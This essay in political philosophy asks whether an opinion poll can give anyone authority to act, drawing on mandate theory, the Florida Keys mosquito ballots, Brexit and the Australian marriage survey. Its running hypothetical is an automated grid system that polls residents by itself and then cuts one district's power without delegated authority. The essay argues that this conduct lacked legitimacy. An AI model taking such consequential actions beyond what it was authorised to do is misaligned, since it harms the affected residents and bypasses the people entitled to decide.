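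A recent trial of two common sedatives shows how much work such consultation can involve. Lewis, Israel and colleagues (2026) report in *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* that staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms, and 92 per cent agreed with or were indifferent to doing the study without consent. The researchers also held nine town halls and nine small discussion groups, and used the groups' comments to revise the patient documents and staff training. The consultation and publicity took an average of 139 staff hours and about $18,822 at each site, even though the trial added little risk to ordinary care.

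By the same reasoning, a survey of the district could improve the plan for the power cuts, for instance by showing how many people keep medicine in the fridge. But the FDA's exception is for patients who can't answer in time, and the grid system had time to ask. Researchers who use the exception also need approval from an ethics board and the FDA, while the grid system wrote the question, interpreted the answers and acted on them by itself.

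### The Florida Keys ballots

Two groups of voters in the Florida Keys gave opposite answers about the same project. The British company Oxitec wanted to release three million genetically modified male mosquitoes in Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people near Key West. Most of the mosquitoes' offspring would die before they could breed, which would reduce the population of a species that carries dengue and Zika. A dengue outbreak that began in 2009 had infected at least 88 residents of the Keys.

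The FDA cleared the trial in August 2016. Because opposition was so vocal, the local mosquito control board put the plan to two non-binding ballots that November, one in Key Haven and one in Monroe County, which includes the Keys. Roen, in *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*, gives the results:

| Ballot | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 (35 per cent) | 419 (65 per cent) |
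| Monroe County | 23,218 (58 per cent) | 16,912 (42 per cent) |

News reports differ on whether Key Haven's residents could also vote in the county ballot. Their votes could not have changed the county result, because the majority was 6,306 and only 643 people voted in Key Haven. According to the Miami Herald's *In Florida Keys, most voters favor GMO mosquito release experiment*, both ballots asked the same question, about a release in Key Haven. If so, nearly all the county's yes votes came from people agreeing to a release where they did not live.

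Scientific American's *Florida Keys Voters Split on Genetically Modified Mosquito Trial* reported that most of the five board members had said they would follow the public vote, but this didn't settle the decision because there were two results. Later that month, the board dropped Key Haven and approved a trial elsewhere in the Keys, at a site it had not yet chosen, according to KUNC's *Florida Keys Approves Trial Of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes To Fight Zika*. In 2021, after a public comment period, the US Environmental Protection Agency permitted trials on three other islands in the Keys.

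A well-run survey could have told the board what Key Haven thought without a ballot. For *Genetically Modified (GM) Mosquito Use to Reduce Mosquito-Transmitted Disease in the US* (2016), Adalja, Sell and colleagues posted a questionnaire in 2015 to all 456 households in the proposed trial neighbourhood. Only 22 per cent of those it reached replied, but 58 per cent of the 86 people who answered the main question opposed the mosquitoes, close to the 65 per cent who voted against them a year later. But the board lacked a reason to count one group rather than the other.

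### Who belongs to the group

Key Haven had a good claim to decide because these mosquitoes fly only a few hundred yards in their lives, so any local harm would fall mainly on its residents. The county also had a claim, because dengue can spread between islands and a successful trial could protect everyone. A petition against the release had more than 168,000 signatures, over twice the population of the Keys, so most signatories must have lived elsewhere. Some of them may have had good arguments, but it is hard to see why they should have had a vote.

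Dong and colleagues' theory can't settle this, since it assumes a fixed list of voters. It also wouldn't have protected Key Haven if that list had been the whole county. The 419 opponents were about 1 per cent of the county's voters, so under the basic veto core they could have blocked the release on their own only if the ballot had offered at least 96 options and they had all ranked Key Haven last.

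Before the vote, "No Consent" signs went up around Key Haven. At a board meeting after the vote, some residents said that a release without their informed consent would violate their human rights. Requiring that consent would have given every resident a veto. *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes* (Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues, 2017) argues that living near a release doesn't make someone a research subject. The released male mosquitoes don't bite, and the researchers do nothing to any particular person. They would need a resident's consent to take her blood or interview her, and generally to use her property for the study. The power cuts differ because the system would deliberately switch off particular homes. Kolopack and colleagues add that fair authorisation for the release as a whole is a separate and critically important question.

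In *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, Resnik (2024) writes that democratic decisions can justify risks to people who haven't individually consented to them, and describes two views of what happened in the Keys. One is that the process was fair because people could vote and petition officials, and Key Haven didn't have to accept a risk it had rejected. Critics reply that three federal agencies took turns claiming jurisdiction, that the company and environmental groups had too much influence, and that the mosquito control district mostly lectured residents instead of listening to them. Early polls found majority support, which turned into opposition after the environmental groups began campaigning, so both the early supporters and the later opponents could claim to speak for the community.

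The grid poll has the same problem. Here, only residents who replied count, a yes means accepting the cuts, and we assume that the 40 people in the district who said no rank the cuts last of four options. If the group is the city, with 1,200 replies, those 40 can block the cuts under the basic veto core only if at least 261 others also rank the cuts last. If the group is the district, with 100 replies, the 40 can block the cuts by themselves. A 50 per cent threshold would pass the plan in either group, since 62 per cent of replies in the city and 60 per cent in the district were yes.

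Another poll can't decide which group is right, because someone would first have to choose whom to ask. The district has the stronger claim because it would bear the burden and its rights are at stake. But if every district could refuse, the city might find no one willing to take the cuts, much as governments have struggled to find sites for nuclear waste. The mosquito project could continue after Key Haven refused because there were other places to go. Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward* quotes the board's chairman, Phil Goodman, as saying that only two precincts in the county had voted against the mosquitoes. The grid system couldn't have looked for a more willing district in the same way, because it had asked the whole city about cutting off just one district.

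## Electoral mandates and whether a poll can create one

Election winners govern people who voted against them, and they often say voters gave them a mandate for particular policies. A defender of the grid system could make the same claim about the 744 yes answers. The yes side won by 24 percentage points, a margin few American presidents have matched. The residents also answered a question about one specific policy, which voters in a presidential election never do.

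### Kelley's statement of the theory

Stanley Kelley set out the theory behind such claims in *Interpreting Elections* (1983), and Dahl criticizes it. On this theory, the winner, or the winner's party, must obey some of the messages about policy that voters send in an election. A message is binding only if it is plain and specific, reflects stable views among both individual voters and the electorate as a whole, and concerns a policy that more than a bare majority supports. The theory also holds that, except in an emergency, a government without a mandate shouldn't make a major policy change unless voters have had a chance to consider it at an election.

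Dahl credits Andrew Jackson with starting the presidential claim to a mandate. Earlier presidents had treated Congress as the people's representative. In 1832 Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Bank of the United States, and the bank became the main issue in that year's election. After he won, even some of his opponents privately saw the result as something like popular approval of his policy. In 1908, before he became president, Woodrow Wilson argued that the president alone speaks for the whole nation.

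Jackson's re-election fits the theory fairly well, because one issue dominated the campaign and voters knew where he stood. Most elections involve dozens of issues, and each voter has one vote to cover all of them.

### Dahl's four propositions

Dahl breaks the presidential theory into four claims about what an election does:

1. It gives the winner constitutional and legal authority.
2. It shows, at a minimum, which candidate the largest number of voters put first.
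3. It shows that a clear majority prefer the winner because of his policies and want him to pursue them.
4. Because his policies reflect the majority's wishes, they ought to prevail when he and Congress disagree.

Kelley accepts claims 1 and 2. Claim 3 is much harder to establish, because a ballot records which candidate someone chose but not why. On election night in 1980, the vice-president-elect, George H. W. Bush, announced that Ronald Reagan had a mandate for peace, prosperity and hope, among other things. Reagan had won a bare majority, 50.9 per cent of the vote, and Democratic candidates had won slightly more than half of the vote for the House of Representatives. Kelley analysed the surveys and found that a substantial share of Reagan's voters cared more about voting against Jimmy Carter, and that there had been no deep shift towards conservatism.

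Landslides are hard to interpret too. Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972 both won by huge margins, and large majorities of the people who cared about certain issues agreed with them on those issues. But no more than 21 per cent of the people surveyed gave any one of these policies as a reason for liking the candidate or his party. In 1984, most voters chose Reagan even though they preferred his opponent, Walter Mondale, on defence spending, civil rights and the environment.

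Claim 4 depends on claim 3, and it would be doubtful even if claim 3 were true, because voters also elect Congress. Dahl concludes that elections give presidents and members of Congress the same right to try to get their policies adopted by constitutional means. He thinks the myth of the mandate does harm because it makes Congress look like a collection of narrow interests and the president like the voice of the public good.

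### What surveys can add

Kelley thought surveys had answered the critics who said nobody could work out what voters meant. Dahl accepts that surveys make a well-supported claim to a mandate possible in principle, but he points out that presidents make their claims long before anyone has analyzed the surveys. The 1940 election was the first that scholars studied systematically with scientific surveys, and their book came out in 1944. No earlier president could have supported a claim to a mandate with evidence available at the time.

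*Did Donald Trump Receive a Mandate for Sweeping Change in 2024?* (Edwards, 2026) uses polls from around the election and the following months to test Trump's claim to an "unprecedented and powerful mandate". Trump won 49.8 per cent of the vote and beat Kamala Harris by about 1.5 points. In a Fox News poll shortly before his inauguration, 42 per cent of registered voters said his victory was a mandate and 51 per cent said it wasn't.

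Edwards also compared Trump's promises with public opinion on each policy and found that they differed in both directions. Trump had clearly promised to end birthright citizenship, which makes most children born in the United States citizens, but only about a third of the public agreed. He never mentioned the country's foreign aid agency during the campaign, yet small majorities supported cutting foreign aid. Clear majorities still opposed closing whole agencies such as that one. Someone who looked only at the election result would have misread public opinion on both subjects.

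Surveys are therefore better at showing that a claim to a mandate is weak than at creating a mandate. If 51 per cent had told Fox News that Trump did have a mandate, this would have shown that most voters believed it, but they could have been wrong, just as people can be wrong about whether an institution is legitimate.

The grid poll compares quite well with Reagan's victory under Kelley's conditions, except that the residents have no officeholder to command.

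| What the theory requires | Reagan's victory in 1980 | The grid poll |
|---|---|---|
| A message specific enough to direct someone | Doubtful, since many of his voters mainly wanted to remove Carter | Yes, about one kind of power cut |
| Stable views | Doubtful, since surveys found no deep shift in opinion | Unknown, because the system asked only once |
| More than a bare majority | 50.9 per cent of votes | 62 per cent of replies, but 37 per cent of the people asked |
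| A chance to consider the policy first | A long campaign about many policies | A few minutes on one policy |
| An office-holder to command | The president | Nobody |

A poll can't make up for its lack of authority by providing extra information about policy, because presidents don't get their authority from such information. John F. Kennedy won less than half of the popular vote in 1960 and had no mandate by Kelley's conditions, but he could sign and veto bills like any other president. According to Edwards, when someone asked Kennedy about his mandate, he reportedly replied, "The mandate is that I am here and you're not." In 2016 Hillary Clinton won more votes than Trump but gained no powers.

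### The median mandate

Some political scientists think elections give instructions about policy, but not to the winner. McDonald, Mendes and Budge, in *What Are Elections For?*, studied 254 elections in 20 democracies between about 1950 and 1995. In the five countries where each district elects one member of parliament, a party won more than half of the votes and then formed a majority government in only 10.9 per cent of elections. In 64.5 per cent, the party that formed a majority government had won the most votes, but less than half of them. In a further 10 per cent, the party that formed a majority government had come second in votes.

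Under proportional representation, where parties win seats roughly in line with their share of the vote, majority support was more common. In 53.7 per cent of cases, the parties in a majority government had together won most of the votes. But they had usually formed their coalition after the election, so voters hadn't chosen it or its programme.

McDonald and his co-authors therefore look for the mandate in the middle of parliament. Suppose five parties, ordered from left to right, hold 20, 25, 10, 30 and 15 of 100 seats. The two on the left have 45 seats and so do the two on the right. Neither side can pass a law without the small party in the middle, which can threaten to join the other side unless it gets a policy close to its own. If voters also line up from left to right, and the middle voter chose the party in the middle of parliament, policy will stay close to what a majority would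 accept. This is the median mandate. Proportional representation should deliver it more reliably, because it keeps each party's share of seats close to its share of votes.

The theory requires voters and parties to understand politics along roughly the same scale, and parties to try to carry out their policies. *Recasting the Meaning of Elections* (2026), a review of three recent books on European politics, argues that these conditions no longer hold well enough. It reads the books as showing that politicians help create the mandates they claim, that people in power can ignore mandates, and that neither parties nor voters now divide in a way that would let a genuine mandate emerge.

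A poll could find the median more directly than an election. The grid system could ask each resident how many hours of cuts per summer would be best. If everyone likes a number less the further it is from their favourite, a majority would prefer the median answer to any other number. The system could then follow the median resident more faithfully than a parliament follows the median voter.

But McDonald and colleagues don't think that a match between policy and preferences is enough for democracy. They consider whether a benevolent despot could serve citizens' interests just as well, and answer that a democracy must have an institution that creates the match, which is repeated elections. A grid system that followed the median because it was designed well would be in the despot's position. Residents couldn't make it continue or replace it if it stopped.

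### Margins of victory as information

McMurray (2017), in *Voting as communicating*, defends mandates with a mathematical model in which votes pool what citizens know. Policies run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and one of them, *z*, would be best for everybody. Each citizen has a hunch about where *z* is and a level of expertise between 0 and 1, where 0 means the hunch is worthless. The two candidates both want the best policy. After the election, the winner estimates *z* from the vote totals and chooses that policy.

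In the equilibrium McMurray studies, citizens with hunches on the left vote for the left-hand candidate, and those with hunches on the right vote for the other. If everyone votes and their average expertise is *q*, the model's assumptions imply that

expected share of votes for the right-hand candidate = ½ + *qz*/4.

In a large electorate, the winner can infer *z*, the best policy, from the vote share. Suppose that average expertise is 1. If the right-hand candidate wins 51 per cent, the best policy is about 0.04, barely right of centre, but if she wins 60 per cent, it is about 0.4. A larger margin therefore justifies a policy further from the centre. This result goes further than Condorcet's jury theorem, in which a majority picks the better of two options, because the winner can find the best point on a scale.

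McMurray notes that the votes in the model could equally well represent answers to an opinion poll, and that the winner could represent an incumbent or another decision-maker. He cites studies in which members of the US Congress shifted their votes in proportion to the last election's margin, and a field experiment in which a public opinion survey influenced how legislators voted.

The grid system could try the same calculation. Let −1 stand for no cuts and 1 for the longest cuts proposed, and suppose that the 62 per cent who said yes had hunches above zero. The best policy is about 0.48 if average expertise is 1, but about 0.96, close to the maximum, if it is one half. The less residents know, the more surprising it is that so many of them agree, so the same poll result supports a more extreme policy. The system would need a good estimate of residents' expertise before it could use the result,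 and a single yes-or-no question doesn't provide one.

The model also assumes that one policy is best for everyone. That might be true if residents disagreed only about how likely a blackout was, but it isn't true when people in the district would lose power and people across town would keep it.

Even when everyone shares the same goal, the model assumes a decision-maker who can already choose the policy. It explains what she should learn from the votes, but not why she is entitled to choose. McMurray suggests that elections could be a useful way to communicate even with autocrats. If so, an autocrat could learn a great deal from a large margin without becoming any more entitled to rule.

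### Trustees and delegates

Kelley's theory says that officials must obey some of the messages voters send. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke thought that a representative owed his constituents his own judgement of their interests, even if they disagreed with it. Political theorists call such a representative a trustee, as opposed to a delegate, who does what her constituents currently prefer. The strictest form of delegation is the imperative mandate, under which voters' instructions bind a representative, who may lose her seat for disobeying them. The French constitution of 1791 prohibited it, and many democracies still prohibit it. One reason, which Dahl takes from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, is that representatives bound by instructions can't make the compromises that legislation usually requires.

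*The paradox of voting and the ethics of political representation* (Guerrero, 2010) argues that how far a representative may act as a trustee, following her own judgement, depends on the share of all adults in her area who voted for her. A mayor who wins 60 per cent of the vote on a turnout of 40 per cent has the support of 24 per cent of adults, while one who wins 52 per cent on a turnout of 80 per cent has the support of about 42 per cent. On Guerrero's view, the second mayor may rely more on her own judgement, although she won by less, and the first should pay more attention to what residents currently want. This gives people a reason to vote even when their candidate is certain to win, since every vote adds to the candidate's freedom to act.

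In *The Rationality of Voting and Duties of Elected Officials*, Arvan (2017) gives Guerrero's reasons for wanting a candidate you support to be a trustee. She will have staff, time and confidential information that you lack. A few people can decide faster than thousands. She can also see how one decision affects another and when to concede a small matter to win a larger one.

Arvan accepts that support matters but thinks that Guerrero measures it badly. You might vote for a candidate because of her economic policy while opposing her plans for butterfly habitats. Her knowledge and efficiency won't help you there, because she will use them to achieve something you don't want. Or you might have agreed with her about butterflies on election day and changed your mind since. A vote can't reveal either disagreement, because you cast it for the whole candidate on a single day. In March 2015, about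 47 per cent of Americans approved of Barack Obama's performance as president, but fewer than 40 per cent supported his aim of a nuclear deal with Iran.

Arvan would therefore use opinion polls to measure support for particular policies between elections. A strong victory gives an official a temporary mandate to act as a trustee. If polls later show that her support has fallen, overall or on one issue, she has a moral duty to act more like a delegate. He requires several independent polls to find the same result over time, with different samples and under public scrutiny. The grid poll wouldn't qualify, because the system ran it once, by itself, and nobody checked it.

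Arvan applies this to the 2016 dispute over whether Obama should nominate a Supreme Court justice in his last year in office. Obama's approval and disapproval ratings were both 48 per cent, so Arvan thinks Obama had about as much reason to act as a trustee as a delegate, and could make a nomination. Only 14 per cent of the public approved of Congress, and a majority wanted the Senate to hold hearings and vote on the nominee. Arvan concludes that the Senate as a whole had a strong duty not to obstruct the nomination, although senators from states that strongly opposed it may have had a duty to try to obstruct it.

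If Arvan is right, polls do more than inform officials, and an official who ignores a sound poll can wrong the people she represents. But this view has two problems. He gives no figure for how low an official's support must fall before she has to follow opinion, and an unpopular official might have to abandon a fair policy that protects a minority just when a majority has turned against that minority. *Voting, Representation, and Institution* supports a more modest point, that representatives have ways to find out what citizens want even if many don't vote. An official could use polls this way and keep Burke's freedom to disagree with them.

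A similar duty might apply to people with a much narrower task. Crupi (2025) argues that delegates who choose a presidential candidate at an American party convention should represent their voters' views as those views change after the primaries. Delegates could use polls as evidence of those views, along with voters' statements, endorsements and political similarities between candidates. Crupi thinks that Democratic delegates in 2024 probably did their duty by nominating Kamala Harris, although many seem to have chosen her for reasons that conflicted with their obligations under party rules.

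### Whether a poll can create the office

These arguments assign duties only to people who already hold an official role. Presidents, senators and convention delegates have the power to decide before they look at any poll. Arvan himself thinks elections remain necessary even if polls measure opinion better, partly because elections hold officials to account and transfer power peacefully.

A defender of the grid system could still try to use Guerrero's scale. On that scale, officials with little support should act as delegates. The system has zero support because no resident voted for it, so it should act purely as a delegate and carry out the majority's wishes.

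However, the scale is a guide to how representatives should use power they already have, so it doesn't apply to someone whom nobody elected or appointed. The losing candidate in the high-turnout election above had the votes of about 38 per cent of adults and the other city's winner had 24 per cent, but only the winner can govern, whether as a trustee or a delegate. If someone with no support at all could count as a delegate, anyone who ran a survey would be entitled to carry out its results.

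An existing office may not always be necessary, since somebody must have created the first offices without holding one. Perhaps a people can found a new institution by a vote that no earlier law provided for, but they would at least have to know that they were creating an institution and what powers it would have. The grid system polled residents on whether to cut the power to one district, not on whether to make it responsible for such decisions, and the city already had a council that they could elect and remove. Even in an election, as Ramelet argues, voting doesn't imply consent to the winner's power.

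In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin (2024) studies informal political representatives, people whom an audience treats as speaking for a group even though no formal procedure chose them. Martin Luther King Jr. was one. So is a neighbour who complains about traffic at a council meeting, if the councillors take her to be speaking for the whole street. She may not know that she has this role.

The council could also treat the grid system as an informal representative, and its poll would tell councillors more about opinion in the city than one neighbour could. But informal representatives only influence the people who decide, and the neighbour can't close the road herself. Salkin also warns that such representatives can misstate what a group wants and that the group often can't hold them to account. In 2015 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented himself as an emissary of the entire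 Jewish people when he opposed a nuclear deal with Iran. A critic replied that 52 per cent of American Jews supported Obama's diplomacy. Since a poll can expose a false claim to speak for others, the city would do well to have someone other than the system check its figures.

### If the council has delegated the decision

Suppose the council has the legal authority to order power cuts during a shortage and may delegate it. It authorizes the grid system to cut power to any district for up to two hours when demand is about to exceed supply, and says the system should consider residents' views when choosing where and when. The system now has delegated authority, and the poll can help it decide how to use that authority. If residents would much rather lose power at three o'clock than at six, and either cut would prevent the blackout, the system should normally choose three.

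The word "delegate" can mislead here because a delegate in Guerrero's sense follows the preferences of the people who elected her. The grid system has delegated authority because the council gave it a task, so it must follow the council's terms even when residents would prefer something else. If 80 per cent of residents favoured four-hour cuts, it could still cut the power for only two hours. If the council had told it to share the burden equally, it couldn't keep cutting power to the same district just because the rest of the city preferred that. It could, however, show the council the poll and ask for different terms.

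Within those terms, the council would also have to decide how closely the system should follow opinion. Guerrero's reasons for trusting a representative's judgement apply quite strongly to a system that measures the load on every cable and can respond in seconds. Arvan's objection also applies, because efficiency doesn't help a resident who thinks it unfair to single out one district. The council could leave technical choices to the system and have it follow residents' views on how to share the burden, with a limit on how much any one district must bear.

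The poll would also matter to the councillors when they voted on the resolution. If several sound polls found that the district opposed the cuts by three to one, Arvan's view suggests its councillor should vote against them, at least if her own support is weak. Councillors from other areas might have reason to vote for them. The council's vote would settle the matter, and residents who disliked the result could vote the councillors out.

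A council resolution can delegate only powers that the council has. If the law requires councillors to approve each cut themselves, or gives the decision to a regulator, the council can't authorise the system to make cuts by telling it to follow a poll. If nobody with the power to decide has delegated any part of the decision to the system, it has no discretion for the 744 yes answers to guide. The system could still send the results to the council, which could order the cuts, refuse them or ask the residents a better question.

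## What gives a vote its authority, and how much of it a poll shares

If the city council voted by 15 to 12 to order the power cuts, residents who opposed them would normally have a duty to put up with them. The 456 residents who said no to the grid system don't acquire such a duty just because 744 others said yes. The size of the majority can't explain the difference, since the council's would be only 56 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in the poll.

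Philosophers have several explanations of why the losers of a vote should accept the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* separates this question from whether democracy is better than other forms of government, since someone could think democracy is better and still deny that anyone has a duty to obey it. The entry also lists three things a state's authority can mean. The state may be justified in forcing people to comply, its orders may create duties to obey, or it may have a right to rule, so that citizens owe it their obedience.

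The grid system cuts off electricity without giving orders, so a defender of the cuts must at least show that forcing them on the district is justified. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, think AI raises this question about force more often than the question about obedience. Their example is a self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed, which makes its passenger go slower without commanding them to.

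### An equal say

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases the authority of a vote on equality. People who share a city disagree about what is fair, and they tend to misjudge each other's interests. A group that imposed its view would be treating its own judgement as worth more than everyone else's. When everyone has an equal say, even the losers can see that the city treats them as equals. Christiano (2011) calls this public equality in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*. On this view, a resident who loses a fair vote and secretly reconnects her supply claims a larger say than her neighbours.

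For a poll to have this kind of authority, residents would need an equal chance to take part and a way to confirm that they had it. If the grid system drew its 2,000 names at random, everyone had the same chance of being asked, but nobody outside the system could check. An equal say also includes influence over the agenda, which residents lacked because the system alone chose the question, the district and the two possible answers.

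Christiano thinks equal votes are particularly suitable when people have roughly equal stakes. He argues that they often do in a modern state, because nearly everyone's important interests depend on the same laws, courts, schools and public services. Residents may also have roughly equal stakes in a city council's decisions as a whole, since someone who loses on electricity may win on buses. But in a single poll about one district's electricity, the stakes are plainly unequal, and no other decisions balance them.

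Douglas Rae's 1969 argument for majority rule has a similar limit. Rae argued that people who don't know which side they will be on should prefer majority rule because it gets them their way most often. Suppose three neighbours vote on many proposals, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose any of them. Under majority rule, you lose only when both of the others disagree with you, so you get your way 75 per cent of the time. If every change needed all three votes, you would get your way every time you opposed a change but only a quarter of the time you wanted one, or 62.5 per cent of the time overall. The people in the district already know whose power the system proposes to cut, so Rae's argument doesn't apply to them.

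They could also become what Christiano calls a persistent minority, a sizeable group that never or almost never gets its way. If the system held a similar poll every summer, the rest of the city could outvote the district every time. Christiano thinks a vote loses its authority over such a group, even if the majority means well, because the group's votes have no effect. He proposes giving the group some power to govern itself or strong rights to be consulted.

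He also thinks a majority has no authority to take away basic rights. If a legislature barred one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two, he would give its decision no weight, even though the harm was small and many people had voted for the legislature. Decisions that are less blatantly unjust can still be binding. If a council chose the district for a poor reason, residents might have to accept the decision even if it was unfair, provided the council hadn't openly treated them as inferiors.

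### Better than a coin flip

Estlund argues in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* that the authority of a vote must depend partly on whether voting tends to produce good decisions. If fairness were the only point of voting, a city could save money by flipping a coin, since all residents would be equally unable to change the outcome. Adding a debate doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the city could still flip a coin afterward between the proposals that had any support left. That would be just as fair but would ignore whatever people had learned.

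Christiano could reply that deciding by coin flip doesn't treat people as equals in his sense, because nobody's judgement affects the result. That is a good answer to the coin flip, but it doesn't explain why anyone should want people's judgements to decide a question if those judgements are no better than chance.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) argues that being better informed doesn't by itself entitle people to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" An engineer might know which cable to switch off, but residents could reasonably doubt that she should have the final say. Estlund requires authority to have a justification that is acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. He doesn't list every view that fails to qualify, but his examples include those of people who are vicious or who think their race should rule others.

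Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. If a jury acquits someone who is guilty, the neighbours still mustn't punish him, and if it convicts someone innocent, the jailer mustn't simply let her go. The verdict binds them, within limits, even when it is wrong, because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make trials fairly good at separating the guilty from the innocent. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people for a similar reason, because democracy does better than chance and better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view can accept. He uses normative consent, the idea that refusing consent may not count when the refusal is wrong, to argue that the quality of the procedure creates a duty to obey.

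Losing voters don't have to change their minds on this account. By contrast, if the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem held, the majority in a large city would almost certainly be right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the minority would have little reason to keep its own opinion. Estlund thinks the theorem can't be applied to democracy, and his own theory needs only a modest tendency towards good decisions.

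To have authority of Estlund's kind, a poll would have to tend to produce correct decisions, and the public would have to be able to recognise that it did. If a court sent jurors a one-line description of a crime and gave them two minutes to tap "guilty" or "not guilty", their answers might be slightly better than chance, but nobody would imprison anyone because of them. The grid poll probably also did better than a coin flip. But the council could hear from engineers, question them in public and take evidence from the district, and residents could accept that procedure at least as easily as the poll.

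### Reasons that losers could accept

Jürgen Habermas thinks that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it in a process of discussion that is itself established by law. Joshua Cohen similarly thinks that a result is legitimate if free and equal people would agree to it after considering the alternatives and the reasons for them. To meet either test, a majority has to offer the minority reasons that the minority could accept, not just outnumber it.

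For example, the council might choose the district because its cable serves no hospitals and its homes have the best insulation. A resident might think the council gave these facts too much weight, but she could see why they mattered. She couldn't be expected to accept "the rest of us outnumber you" as a reason in the same way.

The obvious objection to Cohen is that people still disagree after long discussions. His defenders can settle for a weaker agreement, in which everyone accepts the same reasons as relevant but ranks them differently. Christiano doubts that this solves the problem. If citizens may use only reasons that others accept, some will have to live under laws that ignore what they consider most important, which seems as much of an imposition as losing a vote. Estlund objects instead that if real debates should resemble ideal ones because they will then tend to reach the same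 conclusions, their value lies partly in getting good results, as his own theory says.

Cohen and Habermas would recognise a poll as a decision only if people had time to give reasons and answer objections before anyone counted the votes. The grid system collected no reasons, so it couldn't have told a district resident why the majority wanted her power cut. Habermas also distinguishes formal bodies, such as legislatures and courts, from the informal discussion everywhere else. On his account, an ordinary poll could contribute to that discussion and influence the council without deciding anything.

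### Control and the power to contest

Philip Pettit thinks people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. His standard example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. Governments interfere with people constantly, so Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that citizens remain free only if they share equally in controlling the government. Voting is part of that control, but people must also be able to contest particular decisions, for example through courts, complaints bodies, the press and protest.

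Pettit proposes that losers should be able to regard an unwelcome decision as tough luck, and not as a sign that someone else's will is working against them. A resident could probably see it that way if the council had published its criteria, applied them to every district and heard her appeal. It would be much harder if the system had polled the whole city about her district alone without saying why.

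Whether shared control makes the losers of a vote free is debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this worry about the view of the philosopher Anna Stilz, who also wants citizens not to be subject to another person's will. The losers may not be subject to any one person, but they are still subject to the majority. A right to contest decisions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the council may hear an appeal and still reject it.

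On Pettit's view, a poll gives residents control only if it affects what the system does and they can stop the system afterwards. The grid system did respond to the majority, but only because of how someone had designed it. Like the kind master, it could have stopped responding, and the residents could not have done anything about it.

### Marking the grid poll

The four theories differ on why votes bind people, but their requirements overlap. An equal chance to take part and some control of the agenda matter most to Christiano and Pettit. Estlund, Habermas and Cohen have particular reason to want voters to know the consequences and debate them. If the rule is fixed beforehand, everyone can see that the same procedure applies whoever wins. Pettit's theory gives the clearest reason for letting people challenge and reverse the result.

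| Feature | A council vote on the cuts | The grid poll |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance to take part | Adult residents can vote for councillors | Unknown, because nobody could check how the system chose the 2,000 |
| Control of the agenda | Councillors can amend the plan or propose another | None |
| Notice of the consequences | Councillors can demand reports and question engineers | Very little |
| Debate | Before the vote, in public | None |
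| A rule fixed beforehand | Standing rules say who votes and how many votes are enough | None |
| A way to challenge and reverse | Courts, later council votes and elections | None |

Real councils can be much worse than the one in the table. Councillors may not read the reports, and the public gallery may be empty. Residents can still complain that such a council has broken its own rules. The grid poll had no rules, so nobody can make that complaint about it.

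The system could easily add some of the missing features: it could explain the consequences, invite residents to propose alternatives, give them a fortnight to argue, and announce that it would act if 60 per cent of replies were in favour. But a rule that someone makes for himself doesn't give him power over other people. A stranger who announces that he will cut down any tree the street votes to remove is still trespassing when he follows that rule exactly.

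The rule has to come from someone with the right to make it, which raises the question of where that right comes from. Steingrüber and Baum describe the same difficulty in attempts to choose an AI's values democratically. Any procedure needs assumptions about who votes and what counts as a fair discussion, and some of the people affected may reject them. Voting on those assumptions would require another procedure with its own assumptions. In practice, a city can avoid repeating this process indefinitely by relying on institutions that its residents already know how to influence and change. The grid system had the backing of such an institution only if the council or another lawful body had approved the poll.

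### Brexit and Quebec

A vote can have nearly all the features in the table and still leave the final decision to someone else. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union had a fixed electorate, a long campaign and a turnout of 72 per cent. Leave won with 51.9 per cent. The UK Supreme Court held in the *Miller* case of 2017 that ministers still needed an Act of Parliament to begin withdrawal, because leaving would take away rights that people held under an earlier Act.

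The referendum still influenced Parliament. Most members of the House of Commons had supported staying, but a week after the judgment they backed a bill to begin withdrawal by 498 votes to 114. Many evidently thought they had a duty to respect the result even though the law didn't require them to. Members found it much harder to agree on what the voters had decided, because voters hadn't been asked what should replace membership. In 2019 the Commons rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times.

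The Supreme Court of Canada has treated a referendum as something between binding and merely advisory. In 1995 voters in Quebec rejected sovereignty by just over one percentage point, and the federal government then asked the court whether the province could leave Canada unilaterally. The court ruled in 1998 that it couldn't, even after a referendum in favour, but that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the federal government and the other provinces to negotiate.

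The obligation would be to negotiate, not to reach a particular outcome. The court expected negotiators to consider the rights and interests of Canadians outside Quebec and of minorities within it. It left politicians to judge what counted as a clear question and a clear majority. An Act of 2000 gave the House of Commons a formal role in that judgement.

A city could copy this arrangement by requiring the council to hold a hearing whenever a properly run poll showed clear support for a plan. The poll would then have more force than ordinary advice, but the district could still state its case before anyone cut its power. The 744 yes answers didn't create such a duty. In the Canadian case, the duty came from the constitution and applied to governments that already had the power to negotiate.

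### The Australian marriage survey

In 2017 the Australian government asked voters by post whether the law should allow same-sex couples to marry. It had wanted a compulsory national vote, but the Senate refused to approve one, so the government told the national statistics agency to run a survey. Voting in Australian elections is compulsory, but replying to the survey was voluntary and the result had no legal force, so the survey was in form a very large opinion poll.

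The result was 61.6 per cent yes, almost the same as in the grid poll. Politicians treated it as settling the matter. Parliament passed the law about three weeks later, and only four members of the lower house voted against it.

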